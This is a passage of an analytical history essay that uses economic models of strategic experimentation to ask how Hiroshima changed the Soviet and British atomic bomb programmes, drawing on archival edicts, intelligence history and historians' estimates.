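Economists have a more exact account of how one party's success changes what the others do. It starts with the "two-armed bandit" problem, in which a gambler chooses between a lever that pays a known amount and one whose payoff is unknown. *Strategic Experimentation* (Bolton and Harris, 1999) extended the problem to many gamblers who learn from watching each other. *Strategic Experimentation with Exponential Bandits* (Keller, Rady and Cripps, 2005) then simplified it. In this version, the unknown lever is either good for everyone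 or bad for everyone. A good lever pays out at random times, and a bad one never pays.

The first success by anyone therefore raises p to 1 for everyone. Until then p falls, and it falls faster when more people are trying. Over a short time dt without a success it falls by Kλp(1 − p)dt, where K is the total effort and λ is the rate at which one full programme would succeed if success were possible. Suppose λ is one success every four years on average, and everyone starts with p at 50 per cent. After four years without a success, p is 27 per cent if one programme has been trying and 12 per cent if two have.

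These figures assume that failures are visible. *Strategic Experimentation with Private Payoffs* (2025) models players who can see each other's efforts but not the results, so they can't tell whether a rival is continuing because it has succeeded or because it is still trying. Most governments before August 1945 were in that position at best. Ord recounts that Soviet scientists realised in 1940 that the Americans must be working on a bomb, because the names of prominent physicists had started to disappear from the journals. They could infer the effort from this, but not whether it would succeed.

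Each player can learn from the others' experiments, so each is tempted to let the others pay for them. Keller and colleagues find that the players experiment too little as a result. Bolton and Harris had found that a player may experiment more now to draw the others in sooner, which partly offsets the problem. This incentive disappears in Keller and colleagues' simpler model, because only a breakthrough would encourage the others, and after a breakthrough the player who made it has nothing left to learn from them.

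The players in this model affect each other only through what they learn, like the health authorities testing a new drug or the oil companies exploring a new field that Keller and colleagues give as examples. The model therefore describes the feasibility effect clearly, but it fits 1945 poorly because it leaves out rivalry. A health authority is pleased when a drug works in a neighbouring country, but a government that leaves the experimenting to a hostile power lets that power have the bomb first.

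### Governments without a number

In the simple bet, a state either pays 30 or pays nothing. The model of experimentation corrects this by letting players try for a while and then stop. Suppose the success rate is once in four years, the discount rate is 5 per cent a year, and the ratio between the safe option and a good risky one is still 30 to 100. A lone player should then keep going until p falls to about 7 per cent. Our sceptic, at 15 per cent, would start work and give up after about three and a half years without a success.

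Real governments also spend in stages. According to Ord, the United States spent only $15 million in the three years before the project became a major commitment in September 1942, and more than a hundred times that in the three years after. A sceptical state is therefore likely to be funding some research already, and it should, because a programme that costs 2 is worth funding if it can settle a question worth 10.5. But a bomb could not be tested on a small scale, so even after all the inexpensive experiments, a state had to commit a large sum without being sure the bomb would work, unless another country had already built one.

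A more serious difficulty is that governments rarely have a numerical estimate of p. A committee may report a "reasonable chance" while one physicist is sure and the minister has not read the report. Spending depends on the estimate of whoever can release the money, which may differ greatly from the scientists' estimates.

A government that puts a definite figure on its chance of building a bomb may still be combining two doubts, whether anybody can build one and whether it can do so itself. Suppose two governments will each build only if they see at least a 30 per cent chance of success. The first thinks there is a 25 per cent chance that a bomb is possible and a 60 per cent chance that it could build one if so. The second reverses those figures, so both put their overall chance at 15 per cent. Hiroshima then shows both that a bomb is possible. The first government's estimate rises to 60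 per cent and it builds, while the second's rises only to 25 per cent and it stays out.

### What each cause should look like

A sudden rise in spending after August 1945 could have any of the three causes. Archives are unlikely to contain figures for p, V or C, so the evidence has to come from who reacted, when, and how.

| | Feasibility effect | Stakes effect | Design information |
|---|---|---|---|
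| What changes | p rises | V usually rises | C falls |
| Who reacts most | States that had doubted | States that feel threatened, whatever they believed before | States that get hold of the information |
| When | When the news arrives | When the news arrives, and again if relations worsen | When the documents or people arrive |
| Does it matter who succeeded? | No | Yes, a rival's bomb matters more than a friend's | Only for access |
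| A state already building | Changes little | Pays for more speed | Gets the same result for less |

The news of Hiroshima showed leaders both that an atomic bomb was feasible and how much was at stake, so timing does little to separate the two effects. What leaders believed on 5 August, the day before the bombing, is much better evidence. If they were already convinced that a bomb was feasible, greater confidence can't explain much of what they did next. Design information should reduce costs for a state that is already building a bomb, so a large increase in that state's total spending is evidence against design information as the main cause, unless the state used the information to go faster.

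The causes can also work together. Suppose a state mainly doubts its own ability, so the news raises its estimated chance of success, p, only from 15 to 20 per cent. At the same time, the value it places on success, V, rises from 100 to 130, and some useful documents lower its expected cost, C, from 30 to 25. The expected value of building is now 26, which exceeds the cost of 25, so the state builds. It would not have built if any one of the three changes had not happened, so there is no sensible way to say what share of the decision each of them caused.

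## What changed in the Soviet programme after Hiroshima?

By the summer of 1945, the Soviet Union had been working on a bomb for nearly three years, with fewer people than a large factory employs. Two weeks after Hiroshima, Stalin signed an edict that gave the work priority over everything else in the economy. The programme became much larger, though the same physicist continued to lead the science and followed much the same technical plan.

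### A laboratory with two lathes

The State Defense Committee, the small group under Stalin that ran the country during the war, restarted uranium research on 28 September 1942. It told the Academy of Sciences to report by April 1943 on whether a uranium bomb was possible. In February 1943 it chose the physicist Igor Kurchatov to lead the research, and in April the Academy founded Laboratory No. 2 for him. According to *Kurchatov Institute for science of the Great Victory* (Kovalchuk, Fedoseeva and Yatsishina, 2025), he began with a gram of radium, 20 kilograms of uranium, six tons of steel, two lathes, 30,000 rubles and ten apartments.

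Kurchatov's laboratory had about 50 people in 1943, by Ord's count. *The Soviet Atomic Bomb* (Shamberg, 2001), a US Air Force Academy study of the project's economics, reports from Russian publications that it still had only 74 by the end of April 1944, 25 of them scientists. The government gave it 4 million rubles for that year. The historian David Holloway, author of the standard history, *Stalin and the Bomb*, estimates that the whole project employed about a thousand people in early 1945, or perhaps fewer. Kurchatov and Lavrenty Beria, the head of the secret police, were still planning laboratory work in May 1945, when, according to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *David Holloway's Interview* (2018), they asked Stalin for another 400 people at the laboratory, including support staff.

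The shortage of uranium was worse than the shortage of people. Kurchatov wanted to build an experimental reactor from natural uranium and graphite, which required about 50 tons of very pure uranium. The mine that the government had ordered into production in Tajikistan was supposed to yield 4 tons of uranium salts a year. At that rate he would have waited more than twelve years. In July 1943 he asked the government to accumulate 100 tons by the end of 1945. The first ingot of pure metal, weighing a little over a kilogram, arrived in December 1944. In April 1945 the mines had 565 workers, including the builders, and donkeys and the occasional camel carried ore down from the Pamir Mountains because there were no roads.

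In September 1944, having just read some 3,000 pages of new material on foreign research, Kurchatov wrote to Beria that the position at home was still "completely unsatisfactory". His *Letter, Igor V. Kurchatov, Director of the Soviet Nuclear Program* (1944) asked for an effort that matched the country's importance. The fuller text printed by Kovalchuk and colleagues adds that raw materials and isotope separation were in the worst state, and that other organisations were making no progress because nobody was in overall charge and they underestimated the problem. Kurchatov had proposed a remedy in November 1942, when he suggested to Vyacheslav Molotov, the minister then overseeing the project, that Molotov chair a special committee that included scientists. Kurchatov did not get a special committee until August 1945.

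In December 1944 the State Defense Committee moved oversight of the project from Molotov to Beria, and a few days later it transferred the uranium mines to Beria's ministry, the NKVD, which also ran the prison camps. Lev Ryabev, who later ran the Soviet nuclear industry as the last minister of medium machine building, called this the turning point for the project. There is some support for his view, since Beria ran the programme until 1953, and in May 1945 the government set up a proper mining enterprise in Central Asia, Combine No. 6. But the change of management had brought few people or materials by the spring of 1945. The programme was growing before Hiroshima and would have kept growing without it, and the request for 400 people gives some idea of how fast.

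### The edict of 20 August 1945

The Soviet State Defense Committee (1945) issued an edict on 20 August that granted the crash atomic programme, in 13 clauses, the right to override the economic plan. The programme needed this right because paying more bought much less priority than it would in a market economy. Gosplan, the state planning committee, divided steel, fuel and machinery among the ministries, and a factory could not sell to a higher bidder what the plan had promised to someone else.

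Clause 1 created a Special Committee of nine men under Beria. Two were scientists, Kurchatov and the physicist Pyotr Kapitsa. The others included Georgy Malenkov, who ran the Communist Party's apparatus, and Nikolai Voznesensky, the chairman of Gosplan. Voznesensky's appointment mattered because he was the official most likely to object that the country could not spare the resources, and he now shared responsibility for supplying them.

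Clause 2 put the committee in charge of every stage from finding ore, including deposits in Bulgaria and Czechoslovakia, to producing a bomb. This gave the programme the single leadership that Kurchatov had said it lacked. Under clause 3, a Technical Council made up mostly of scientists would examine research plans and plant designs before the committee considered them.

Clause 4 set up the First Main Directorate, in effect a new industrial ministry, to run the laboratories, design offices and factories. Clause 10 appointed Boris Vannikov to head it and released him from his post as commissar of munitions. Clause 12 gave the committee ten days to list the organisations and factories it wanted to take over. The directorate soon received Laboratory No. 2 and Combine No. 6, along with several plants and a design institute from the munitions commissariat.

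Clauses 5 and 6 required the committee to draw up a plan, let it issue orders binding on other departments, and allowed it to take anything that needed a government decision straight to Stalin. Chernyshev (2025), who works at the weapons laboratory in Sarov, writes that the committee's decisions essentially had no legal force. That is hard to reconcile with clause 6, but any lack of legal force can't have made much practical difference, because Stalin himself signed the decrees the committee drafted.

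Clause 7 reversed the usual planning procedure, in which a ministry asked for money, workers and materials and then bargained over how much it would get. Now the Special Committee decided what the directorate needed, and Gosplan entered the result under the heading "Special Expenditures". Clause 8 created an office inside Gosplan to make sure this happened, and freed one of Gosplan's deputy chairmen from all his other duties to run it.

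Artemov (2020), in *Nuclear Project in the National Economic Planning System*, describes how the project's requests went automatically into the national balances, the tables planners used to match supplies of metal, fuel, electricity and equipment to their uses. Suppliers received special orders and knew they could face criminal charges if they failed to fill them. The project therefore avoided the shortages that affected everyone else.

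Clause 9 put all the project's costs, including work done for it by other ministries, into the state budget under the same "Special Expenditures" heading, and had the State Bank finance its construction. It also exempted the directorate and its institutes from registering their staff with the finance authorities, who normally used staff lists to hold down the payroll. The directorate could therefore hire as many people as it liked without finance officials knowing how many it employed.

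The edict's distribution list shows how closely the government guarded the programme's purpose. Only five men received the whole text. The finance commissar, Arseny Zverev, received only clause 9, which does not mention uranium or a bomb.

Clause 11 denied all organisations and individuals "any right whatsoever to interfere" in the directorate's work, or to ask for information about it, without the State Defense Committee's permission. This protected secrecy. It also freed the directorate, which answered to Beria's committee, from the planners, bankers, party officials and inspectors who oversaw Soviet factories, any of whom could hold up a project by asking why it had exceeded its plan.

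Clause 13 made Beria responsible for organising foreign intelligence work to obtain fuller "technical and economic information" on the uranium industry and atomic bombs, and put him in charge of the work of all intelligence agencies in this field, including the army's. Soviet spies had been supplying such information since 1941, so the clause enlarged and centralised an existing operation. By the end of September the committee had its own bureau for translating and processing the material.

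The edict created a Special Committee that could keep drawing on the economy until it had a bomb, and set no budget or target date. Stalin dissolved the State Defense Committee in September 1945, but the Special Committee moved to the ordinary government and lasted until Beria's arrest in June 1953.

### From the edict to the first test

The committee brought 20 more institutions into the work on 28 September. But at the end of 1945 the country's main physics institutes had only about 340 physicists, of whom about 140 worked on nuclear physics, and Chernyshev counts just over 100 people in the relevant branch of chemistry. The government could not quickly increase these numbers by decree. It ordered new university courses in December, and by 1949 these were supplying the First Main Directorate with 760 graduates a year.

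Stalin received Kurchatov at the Kremlin on the evening of 25 January 1946, with Molotov and Beria present. *Handwritten notes by Igor V. Kurchatov, Director of the Soviet Nuclear Program* (1946) is the best evidence of what Stalin wanted. He told Kurchatov that small-scale work was a waste of time and that he should work broadly, "on a Russian scale", though the resources should go into the main lines of work. He promised the "utmost assistance" and said that Kurchatov did not have to look for the cheapest methods.

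Much of the hour was spent on the scientists' living conditions. Stalin thought that the state, though it had suffered much, could still let several thousand people live well, and several thousand live very well, with country houses and cars. In March the government published a scale of rewards for its researchers. The leader of a team that developed a proven method of producing plutonium would get a million rubles.

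Kurchatov wrote his notes at the time, though they are reported speech rather than a transcript. Other well-known remarks by Stalin about the bomb have weaker support. Boris Chirkov, the first director of Combine No. 6, wrote in his memoirs that Stalin told him the Americans expected a Soviet bomb in 10 to 15 years. By Chirkov's account, Stalin thought the Americans would need about five years to arm their air force with atomic bombs, and wanted a Soviet bomb by then. Shamberg is impressed by how accurate this estimate proved, but its accuracy is also a reason to be wary, since Chirkov was writing after the event. Soviet participants in the Potsdam conference of July 1945 attributed remarks to Stalin there about speeding up the project, but Holloway points out that these also come from memoirs.

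By the summer of 1946 the project had deadlines. On 21 June the Soviet Council of Ministers (1946) told a new weapons laboratory, Design Bureau No. 11, to develop two versions of a "jet engine", the code name for the bomb. Both versions followed American designs. The plutonium version was due for a ground test by 1 January 1948 and the uranium-235 version by 1 June 1948. Versions that an aircraft could drop were due by March 1948 and January 1949 respectively.

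The resolution shows how the privileges of August 1945 applied to one establishment. It gave the bureau up to 100 square kilometres of a nature reserve and approved 30 million rubles for the first buildings, more than seven times what Laboratory No. 2 had received in all of 1944. The NKVD's successor, the Ministry of Internal Affairs, could start building without an approved design or cost estimate and would be paid whatever it spent. The bureau did not have to register its staff. People sent to work there got 75 to 100 per cent extra pay, and the scientists, engineers and managers got three meals a day while the country was still short of food. The resolution, which Stalin signed, also provided 1,200 metres of carpet, three aircraft, a railway carriage that could be attached to passenger trains, and 5,000 dollars for foreign books and journals.

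Kurchatov started his experimental reactor in Moscow on 25 December 1946, with 45 tons of uranium, much of it captured in Germany, and about 400 tons of graphite. He had begun planning the factories before the reactor was running. In a November 1945 letter, quoted in Bukharin's study of Soviet nuclear secrecy, *The Cold War Atomic Intelligence Game, 1945–70*, he was already arguing with Beria about where to put the plutonium plant. In March 1946 he had engineers start designing the first production reactor. Like the Americans, the Soviet leaders committed themselves to large plants while research was still under way.

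The production reactor, in the Urals, reached full power in June 1948. It broke down repeatedly, and the engineers shut it from January to March 1949 for major repairs. The first plutonium bomb exploded at Semipalatinsk in Kazakhstan on 29 August 1949, almost 20 months after the date set in the 1946 resolution. American officials were still shocked at how fast the Soviet Union had got its bomb. The enrichment plants did worse than the reactor and produced no highly enriched uranium until 1951, according to Holloway. Chernyshev puts the Soviet stock of plutonium at the end of 1949 at 19 kilograms, by which time American reactors had produced about 950.

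### How large did the project become?

The following figures are the closest available from before and after August 1945. They cover different years, and some of the later ones date from after the first Soviet test.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Control | Molotov, then Beria from December 1944 | Special Committee under Beria, reporting to Stalin |
| Place in the plan | One wartime project among many | "Problem Number One" |
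| People in the whole project | about 1,000 or fewer (early 1945) | over 600,000 (1951) |
| Workers at the Central Asian uranium mines | 565 (April 1945) | over 18,000 (start of 1950) |
| Uranium supply | target of 4 tons of salts a year (from 1943) | about 1,180 tons in ore and concentrate (1949) |
| Money | 4 million rubles for Laboratory No. 2 (1944) | 30 million rubles for the first buildings of one design bureau (1946) |
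| Rule for paying builders at the weapons laboratory | No such laboratory | Actual expenditure, without an approved estimate |
| Reactors | None | Experimental (December 1946) and production (June 1948) |

Holloway quotes an official figure of 600,000 for the programme's workforce in 1951. About 200,000 of these people mined uranium in Eastern Europe, mainly in East Germany, and more than 100,000 prospected and mined in the Soviet Union. Over 200,000 worked in construction, and about 100,000 worked in the laboratories and plants. The total at the time of the first test was probably smaller, since the supply of uranium grew by about 60 per cent between 1949 and 1950 alone. Even without the miners and prospectors, the 1951 figure is over 300,000, more than twice the Manhattan Project's peak workforce.

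Prisoners did a large part of the construction, though the exact share is unknown. Bukharin reports more than 20,000 prisoners at the plutonium complex in late 1947 and about 10,000 at the weapons laboratory. Shamberg says about 45,000 people, most of them prisoners, built the plutonium complex in 1947 and 1948. This fits Bukharin's figure only if the number of prisoners rose or the 45,000 were not all there at once. For the gaseous diffusion plant, where uranium was enriched, Shamberg gives 7,000 prisoners and Bukharin over 18,000 in 1950–51.

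In 1950 the 15 camps that supported nuclear construction held about 100,000 people, according to Bukharin. That may overstate the number working on nuclear sites, because a camp could supply labour to other projects. Soldiers made up much of the rest of the construction force. The authorities worried that prisoners would talk, so they sent those who finished a nuclear project to the remote camps at Vorkuta for the rest of their sentences. After their release, none could return to central Russia until 1955.

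Most of the growth in uranium supply came from outside the Soviet Union. In 1949 Combine No. 6 produced 200 tons and the mines in Eastern Europe produced 979. Chernyshev thinks an all-out effort before August 1945 would hardly have brought the bomb forward, because the Soviet Union had no uranium to work with. The shortage was partly a result of the low priority given to the work, since the government had done little prospecting and employed only a few hundred miners. Geologists found uranium once the need became urgent, but the richest source, the Erzgebirge mountains on the German-Czech border, was under German control until May 1945, and the Soviet authorities recognised the size of its deposits only in 1946. An earlier edict could therefore have produced more mines in Central Asia and perhaps better plans for the plants, but not much of the ore that supplied them.

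The project's total cost is harder to establish than its size. The state paid the project's actual expenses without a budget limit, and the State Bank gave it a credit line that the budget later repaid. Some suppliers received extra resources for their atomic orders, while others had to fill them from their own reserves. Artemov notes that even the first five-year plan for the atomic industry, which Stalin approved in October 1949, gave only an approximate figure for investment and none for running costs. A total in rubles would also undervalue prison labour, and converting it into dollars would add another large error. The workforce and the tonnage of uranium are better measures of what the country gave up.

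Artemov concludes that the project disorganised the rest of the economy and that the leadership thought the bomb was worth it. Ministries protested that atomic orders would wreck the plans they had already agreed, but the Special Committee ignored them. When the geology ministry failed to find as much uranium as the committee had demanded, the minister and his first deputy lost their jobs and several senior geologists went on trial. Artemov also finds that the committee showed some restraint, because several of its members were responsible for the wider economy and could not ignore its other needs. After Beria fell in 1953, his former colleagues accused him of sabotaging the project by spending too little.

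## How much of the Soviet change was due to the proof itself?

Stalin signed the edict that created the crash programme exactly two weeks after Hiroshima, but the bombing was only one of several changes for the Soviet project that summer. A mission to Germany found a store of uranium, a spy delivered a description of the American bomb, Truman hinted to Stalin that the United States had a new weapon, and the war was over by the middle of August.

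### What the spies had already delivered

Soviet intelligence learned in September 1941 that Britain had decided to build a bomb, and soon afterwards obtained the MAUD Committee's report, probably from John Cairncross, one of five Cambridge graduates who spied for Moscow. This intelligence led to nothing for most of a year. In his interview with the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History, Holloway explains that a weapon that would take three years to build was no help while the German army was advancing on Moscow, and that Beria distrusted the Cambridge spies because their material seemed too good. The work restarted in September 1942 after Stalin received separate intelligence about a German project.

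Kurchatov was easier to convince. When he read the British report late in 1942, he decided that very good physicists had written it and that a bomb was much more feasible than Soviet scientists had thought. His colleagues Yakov Zeldovich and Yulii Khariton had reached a similar view on their own. In 1941, they built on a paper that Peierls had published openly and calculated a critical mass of 10 kilograms, but Germany invaded before they could publish.

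The best intelligence came from Los Alamos. Klaus Fuchs, a German-born physicist on the British team there, and Ted Hall, an American, both reported that plutonium would not work in a gun-type bomb and needed implosion. Soviet physicists had no plutonium to test, so they could not yet have discovered this themselves. In a talk at the Carnegie Council (2010), Gordin called this information crucial and put the most relevant spy material at about 1,000 pages. Fuchs supplied a detailed description of the plutonium bomb in June 1945. Agents also reported that the Americans would test it on 10 July, six days before the actual test, and expected a yield of 5 kilotons, about a quarter of what the test produced.

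Moscow therefore had plenty of design information by the early summer of 1945, and the war in Europe had ended. Yet the expansion that Beria and Kurchatov had requested in May was still for laboratory work. If design information had been enough to start a crash programme, Stalin would have started one before August. Something else made him willing to pay for factories, although the spies' material may have mattered a great deal after that.

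### A hint at Potsdam

On the evening of 24 July, during the Potsdam conference, Truman told Stalin that the United States had a "new weapon of unusual destructive force", but did not say that it was atomic. OSTI's *Potsdam and the Final Decision to Use the Bomb* follows Truman's version, in which Stalin replied that he hoped the Americans would make good use of it against the Japanese. The British foreign secretary, Anthony Eden, remembered only a thank you, and Stalin's interpreter remembered only a nod.

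Accounts of what Stalin did next are no more certain. In their memoirs, Marshal Georgy Zhukov, Molotov and the diplomat Andrei Gromyko all describe him saying that the Soviet project had to speed up, or the Americans would use the bomb to shape the post-war settlement. In Pruitt (2018), *The Hiroshima Bombing Didn't Just End WWII*, the historian Gregg Herken treats this as established. A 1995 review of Holloway's book in The New York Review of Books is more cautious. The reviewer had met a Russian historian who claimed to have overheard Stalin giving such an order, but gave the story little weight because the historian's own book contained many serious errors.

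Stalin may well have said it. But no decree followed in the 13 days before Hiroshima, and his plans for the war against Japan suggest he was not yet in a hurry. By Holloway's account, Stalin had set the Soviet attack for 10 August and did not change the date after talking to Truman. After Hiroshima, he moved the attack 48 hours earlier. If Japan surrendered before he joined the war, he stood to lose the territory Roosevelt and Churchill had promised him. He would have had the same reason to hurry on 24 July if he had expected the new weapon to end the war within weeks.

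Stalin may not have known that the Americans were about to use the bomb. Carnegie Quarterly's *Stalin & the Bomb* (1995), an account of Holloway's research, says Fuchs reported that they planned to bomb Japan if the test succeeded. But in 2018 Holloway said he had seen no document showing that Moscow knew of the plan.

### Peace and German uranium

The end of the war freed people and factories, without which the edict would have been nearly impossible. If the Americans had bombed a city in 1942, Stalin could hardly have spared his munitions commissar to build reactors. But he had begun demobilising the army and converting industry in May and June 1945, and the bomb project did not get a large share of the freed people and factories until August. Japan's surrender was closer to the date of the edict, but the war in the Far East had never strained the Soviet economy as the war with Germany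 had.

Even without Hiroshima, the project would probably have grown somewhat once the war ended. Stalin was also putting a great deal of money into rockets, radar and jet engines. Holloway explains that science had contributed much less to the Soviet war effort than to the British or American one, and that Stalin wanted to be ready for another major war, which he expected in 20 or 30 years. A bomb project would have been one of his priorities, though not necessarily the highest.

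The uranium came from a mission that Khariton and another physicist, Isaak Kikoin, joined in May 1945. They found about 100 tons of uranium oxide hidden in the German town of Neustadt. Khariton recalled Kurchatov saying that it saved a year in building the experimental reactor, which is believable given how little uranium Soviet mines were producing. The find explains when the reactor started, but not why the government decided in August to build an industry. That industry would need far more uranium, and according to Holloway, the government did not know at the time where to get it.

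The Americans had also been trying to keep German uranium out of Soviet hands. They removed about 1,000 tons of uranium oxide from territory due to become part of the Soviet zone, and Groves had a plant near Berlin bombed because it made uranium metal. Soviet intelligence knew about these efforts, although it is unclear how soon. They were better evidence than a stolen document that the Americans took the bomb seriously, because a document could be forged and the Americans would hardly have bombed a factory to support a forgery.

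| Date | What Moscow learned or gained | What happened to the project |
|---|---|---|
| Autumn 1941 | The MAUD report | Nothing for most of a year |
| May 1945 | Peace in Europe, then German uranium | A request for 400 more people |
| June 1945 | Fuchs's description of the bomb | No known change |
| 24 July 1945 | Truman's hint | An order to speed up, known only from later recollections |
| 6–15 August 1945 | Hiroshima, Nagasaki, the Smyth Report and Japan's surrender | The edict of 20 August |

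### Did Hiroshima settle a doubt?

The main argument for a feasibility effect is that none of the earlier events produced a crash programme. Soviet intelligence had reported for years that the Americans were building a bomb, and roughly how, but Moscow had no assurance that the reports were true. A KGB officer wrote to a colleague that Beria had suspected from the beginning that the enemy was trying to draw the Soviet Union into enormous spending on work that had no future. The Independent quotes Beria warning an intelligence adviser, "If this is disinformation, I'll put you all in the cellar".

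After Hiroshima, nobody could suppose that the intelligence about the bomb was a trick, and the bomb dropped on Nagasaki was of the type that Fuchs had described. On this view, proof of feasibility mattered mainly because it made the design information believable. Moscow already had the files, but anyone who suspected they were a trap would not have built factories based on them.

This argument is good but has some weaknesses. The stories about Beria come at least partly from intelligence officers, who had an interest in explaining why their superiors had neglected their work. A critical review, *David Holloway. Stalin and the Bomb*, points out that Beria started and directed the atomic espionage and first drew Stalin's attention to the Allied plans in early 1942. He might have collected more reports because he doubted the ones he had, but he also took charge of the project in December 1944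 and asked Stalin to enlarge it the following May, so he can't have been sure that the reports were a hoax.

Hiroshima showed that somebody could build a bomb, but Beria went on doubting his own people's bomb until he saw it explode. He had the spies' data checked repeatedly, using parallel laboratories, and when Kurchatov started the experimental reactor, Beria wanted to know how he could be sure it was running. After the 1949 test, he drove up to a physicist who had watched the American tests of 1946 and asked whether this one had looked the same.

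### Or did it raise the stakes?

The main objection is that Hiroshima also made the bomb matter more to Soviet leaders, so the date of the edict cannot show how much of the change was due to the proof. According to Carnegie Quarterly, none of Stalin, Beria and Molotov understood before August the role that atomic weapons would soon play in international relations. If so, they could have believed everything Fuchs reported and still thought the project was not urgent.

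As far as anyone knows, Stalin's reasons concerned power. In American Experience's *Soviet Reactions to Hiroshima*, Holloway says that the Soviet leaders saw the bombing as directed against them, to deprive them of gains in the Far East and to intimidate them over Europe. Stalin wanted to end the American monopoly and, until he could, to show that it didn't frighten him. Holloway thinks Stalin would still have wanted a bomb even if Truman had told him everything beforehand.

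The uranium shortage also suggests that the stakes drove the change. Stalin committed the economy to the bomb before he knew whether the Soviet Union could find the ore, a question that the success of the richest country in the world had not settled. If his government had only lost its doubts about the physics, it might have sent out prospectors first. Stalin also told Kurchatov not to look for the cheapest methods, which fits a government that was paying for speed.

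A later decision shows the stakes effect almost in isolation. In the summer of 1949, Soviet physicists recommended developing a hydrogen bomb, which uses a fission bomb to set off a much larger explosion. Beria, preoccupied with the first atomic test, did nothing. On 31 January 1950, Truman announced that the United States would build such a weapon. Nobody had shown that it could work, and Truman's scientific advisers had opposed it. Beria immediately asked for draft decrees, and Stalin signed them within the month. Beria wrote in his covering letter that the weapon would be difficult and very expensive, but that the Soviet Union needed it because the enemy was going to have it.

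By 1950, the laboratories and factories existed, the atomic test had been done, and Beria had learned to take American projects seriously. During the war, he and Stalin had also known that the Americans were working on an unproven weapon, but had done little about it. They may have responded differently in 1950 because the United States was no longer an ally. They may also have learned from Hiroshima to believe American physicists, in which case the 1950 response was partly due to the proof of 1945.

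### What the historians conclude

The proof that a bomb could be built is hard to separate from the other causes of the Soviet change. According to Publishers Weekly's description of Holloway's *Stalin and the Bomb*, Hiroshima alerted Stalin to the bomb's strategic importance. According to The Portobello Bookshop's description, Stalin launched the programme only after the Americans had shown that a bomb could be built. Holloway includes both in his explanation. He told the museum's interviewer that the background to the edict was that the bomb worked, was more destructive than the Soviet leaders had anticipated, and had devastated a city. But when he discusses Stalin's motives, he writes mostly about the American monopoly.

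According to the Rising Powers Initiative's summary of Campbell Craig and Sergey Radchenko's history of the bomb and the origins of the Cold War, Stalin was sure that the Americans meant to use the weapon against Russia, and would stop at nothing to build his own. In *Did Hiroshima Save Japan From Soviet Occupation?*, Radchenko concludes that the bombing made the Cold War "practically inevitable". Holloway instead thinks that Stalin expected diplomatic pressure and did not believe an attack was likely soon. I think the evidence favours Holloway, because demobilisation continued through 1946 and 1947. Fuchs's reports also told Moscow how few bombs the Americans had, only nine in 1946 and thirteen in 1947.

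Gordin gives more weight to the proof itself, at least for the scientists. He says they began knowing that the problem was soluble, which the Americans had not known at the start of the war. Schweber, Wellerstein and colleagues (2011), in *Contingencies of the early nuclear arms race*, also consider this knowledge important for Soviet physicists. It would have meant little to Kurchatov, who was already convinced. But very few of his colleagues had seen the spies' reports, and the hundreds of scientists who joined after August learned from Hiroshima that a bomb was feasible.

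The feasibility effect was therefore probably real, but strongest among people who had doubted the intelligence or never seen it. It can explain why Beria and Stalin stopped treating the bomb as a research topic, but it is a poor explanation of why they put the bomb ahead of rebuilding a ruined country. The American monopoly explains that much better. We don't know whether Stalin would have ordered a crash programme for either reason alone.

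### How much time did the spies save?

Estimates of what espionage contributed concern how long the programme took, and they take Stalin's decision for granted. Carnegie Quarterly reports that the Soviet Union could have built a bomb without intelligence by 1951 or 1952, two or three years later than it did. Georgy Flerov, a physicist who had urged Stalin in 1942 to restart the research, said espionage saved one or two years at most, in an interview described in Salon's *The spy who changed everything* (2017). According to Gordin, the Soviets would have needed "not much longer" without espionage.

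Neither the spies nor the scientists are neutral witnesses. In the 1990s former intelligence officers claimed that their information had produced the bomb. This angered the scientists, who published secret records to show what they had done themselves. According to History Today's *Catching Fuchs*, the scientists admitted that the intelligence had helped them avoid wrong approaches but said it had left them many problems to solve. The dispute was also about national pride, because it raised the question of whether Russia could catch up with the West only by stealing from it.

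Gordin's low estimate is based on how much the Americans had published. The Smyth Report was supposed to contain only what a well-equipped laboratory could work out within one or two years, but that could still save another country a good deal of time. The Soviet government also distributed its translation widely. By contrast, only the heads of large laboratories and their deputies could see the spies' material, and they had to sign for it. The spies' documents were incomplete, often out of date, and contained nothing about how big the factories should be.

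Wellerstein (2015), in *Why spy?*, doubts that anyone can reliably estimate how much time the Soviets saved, because their scientists redid all the work independently. As a rough comparison, he notes that the Americans took about 22 months to go from their first experimental reactor to their first production reactor, and the Soviets took about 19. Three months would be a small saving, but reactors were the part of the project on which Smyth had published a fair amount, and the comparison leaves out the bomb's design, where Fuchs helped most. It also compares a rich country with a devastated one, so similar times may conceal considerable help.

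### Proof without a usable design

The hydrogen bomb offers a cleaner comparison, because the early American design that Fuchs had passed on did not work. Soviet scientists pursued it without success until early 1954, according to Holloway's *New Light on Early Soviet Bomb Secrets*. Meanwhile the physicist Andrei Sakharov had devised a more limited weapon, which yielded about 400 kilotons in August 1953. The Americans had exploded a ten-megaton device in November 1952, but Moscow learned so little about it that officials were not sure it was thermonuclear. When the Americans tested another on 1 March 1954, Soviet aircraft collected the debris, and analysis confirmed what kind of explosion it had been. Sakharov, Zeldovich and their colleagues tested their own equivalent of the American design in November 1955, about 20 months after the March test. The New York Times' *Spy's Role in Soviet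 H-Bomb Now Discounted* (1990) reported that experts suspected they had deduced the secret from fallout, but Holloway says that they did not analyse the debris in that way. In a letter written just before the 1955 test, Kurchatov and others said they did not know whether the Americans had found the same principle, but thought so from the size of the explosions. That size seems to have been their best clue, though they also had years of work to draw on and ideas, some from Fuchs, whose importance neither side had at first recognised. Even here the effect of the proof is uncertain, because Holloway dates the decisive idea only to the early months of 1954, and it may have come before the March test.

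## What did Hiroshima change in Britain?

Britain had its own scientists on the American bomb project, while the Soviet government had only spies' reports about it. The MAUD Committee had convinced British officials in 1941 that a bomb was feasible, so the proof at Hiroshima should by itself have changed little in Britain.

British officials were planning for the post-war period well before the bombing. In 1943 they accepted a junior role in the American project, partly to gain the technical knowledge for a later British one. In November 1944 six scientists met in Washington and drew up a plan for a British research establishment costing about £1.5 million. They included James Chadwick, who led the British team at Los Alamos, and John Cockcroft, who ran the Anglo-Canadian laboratory in Montreal. Martin-Haugh's *A history of particle and nuclear physics at Harwell and RAL* lists the meeting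 among Harwell's origins. The committee in charge of Britain's wartime project, code-named Tube Alloys, endorsed the plan in April 1945.

Military planners were also thinking about the bomb. The National Archives' *'Only a bold course can save civilisation'* describes a report on the future of war that Sir Henry Tizard, who had been instrumental in developing radar, presented in June 1945. Although nobody had yet tested an atomic bomb, his committee concluded after hearing 100 witnesses that one aircraft carrying such a bomb could do as much damage as 1,000 with ordinary bombs.

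### The ministers who had not been told

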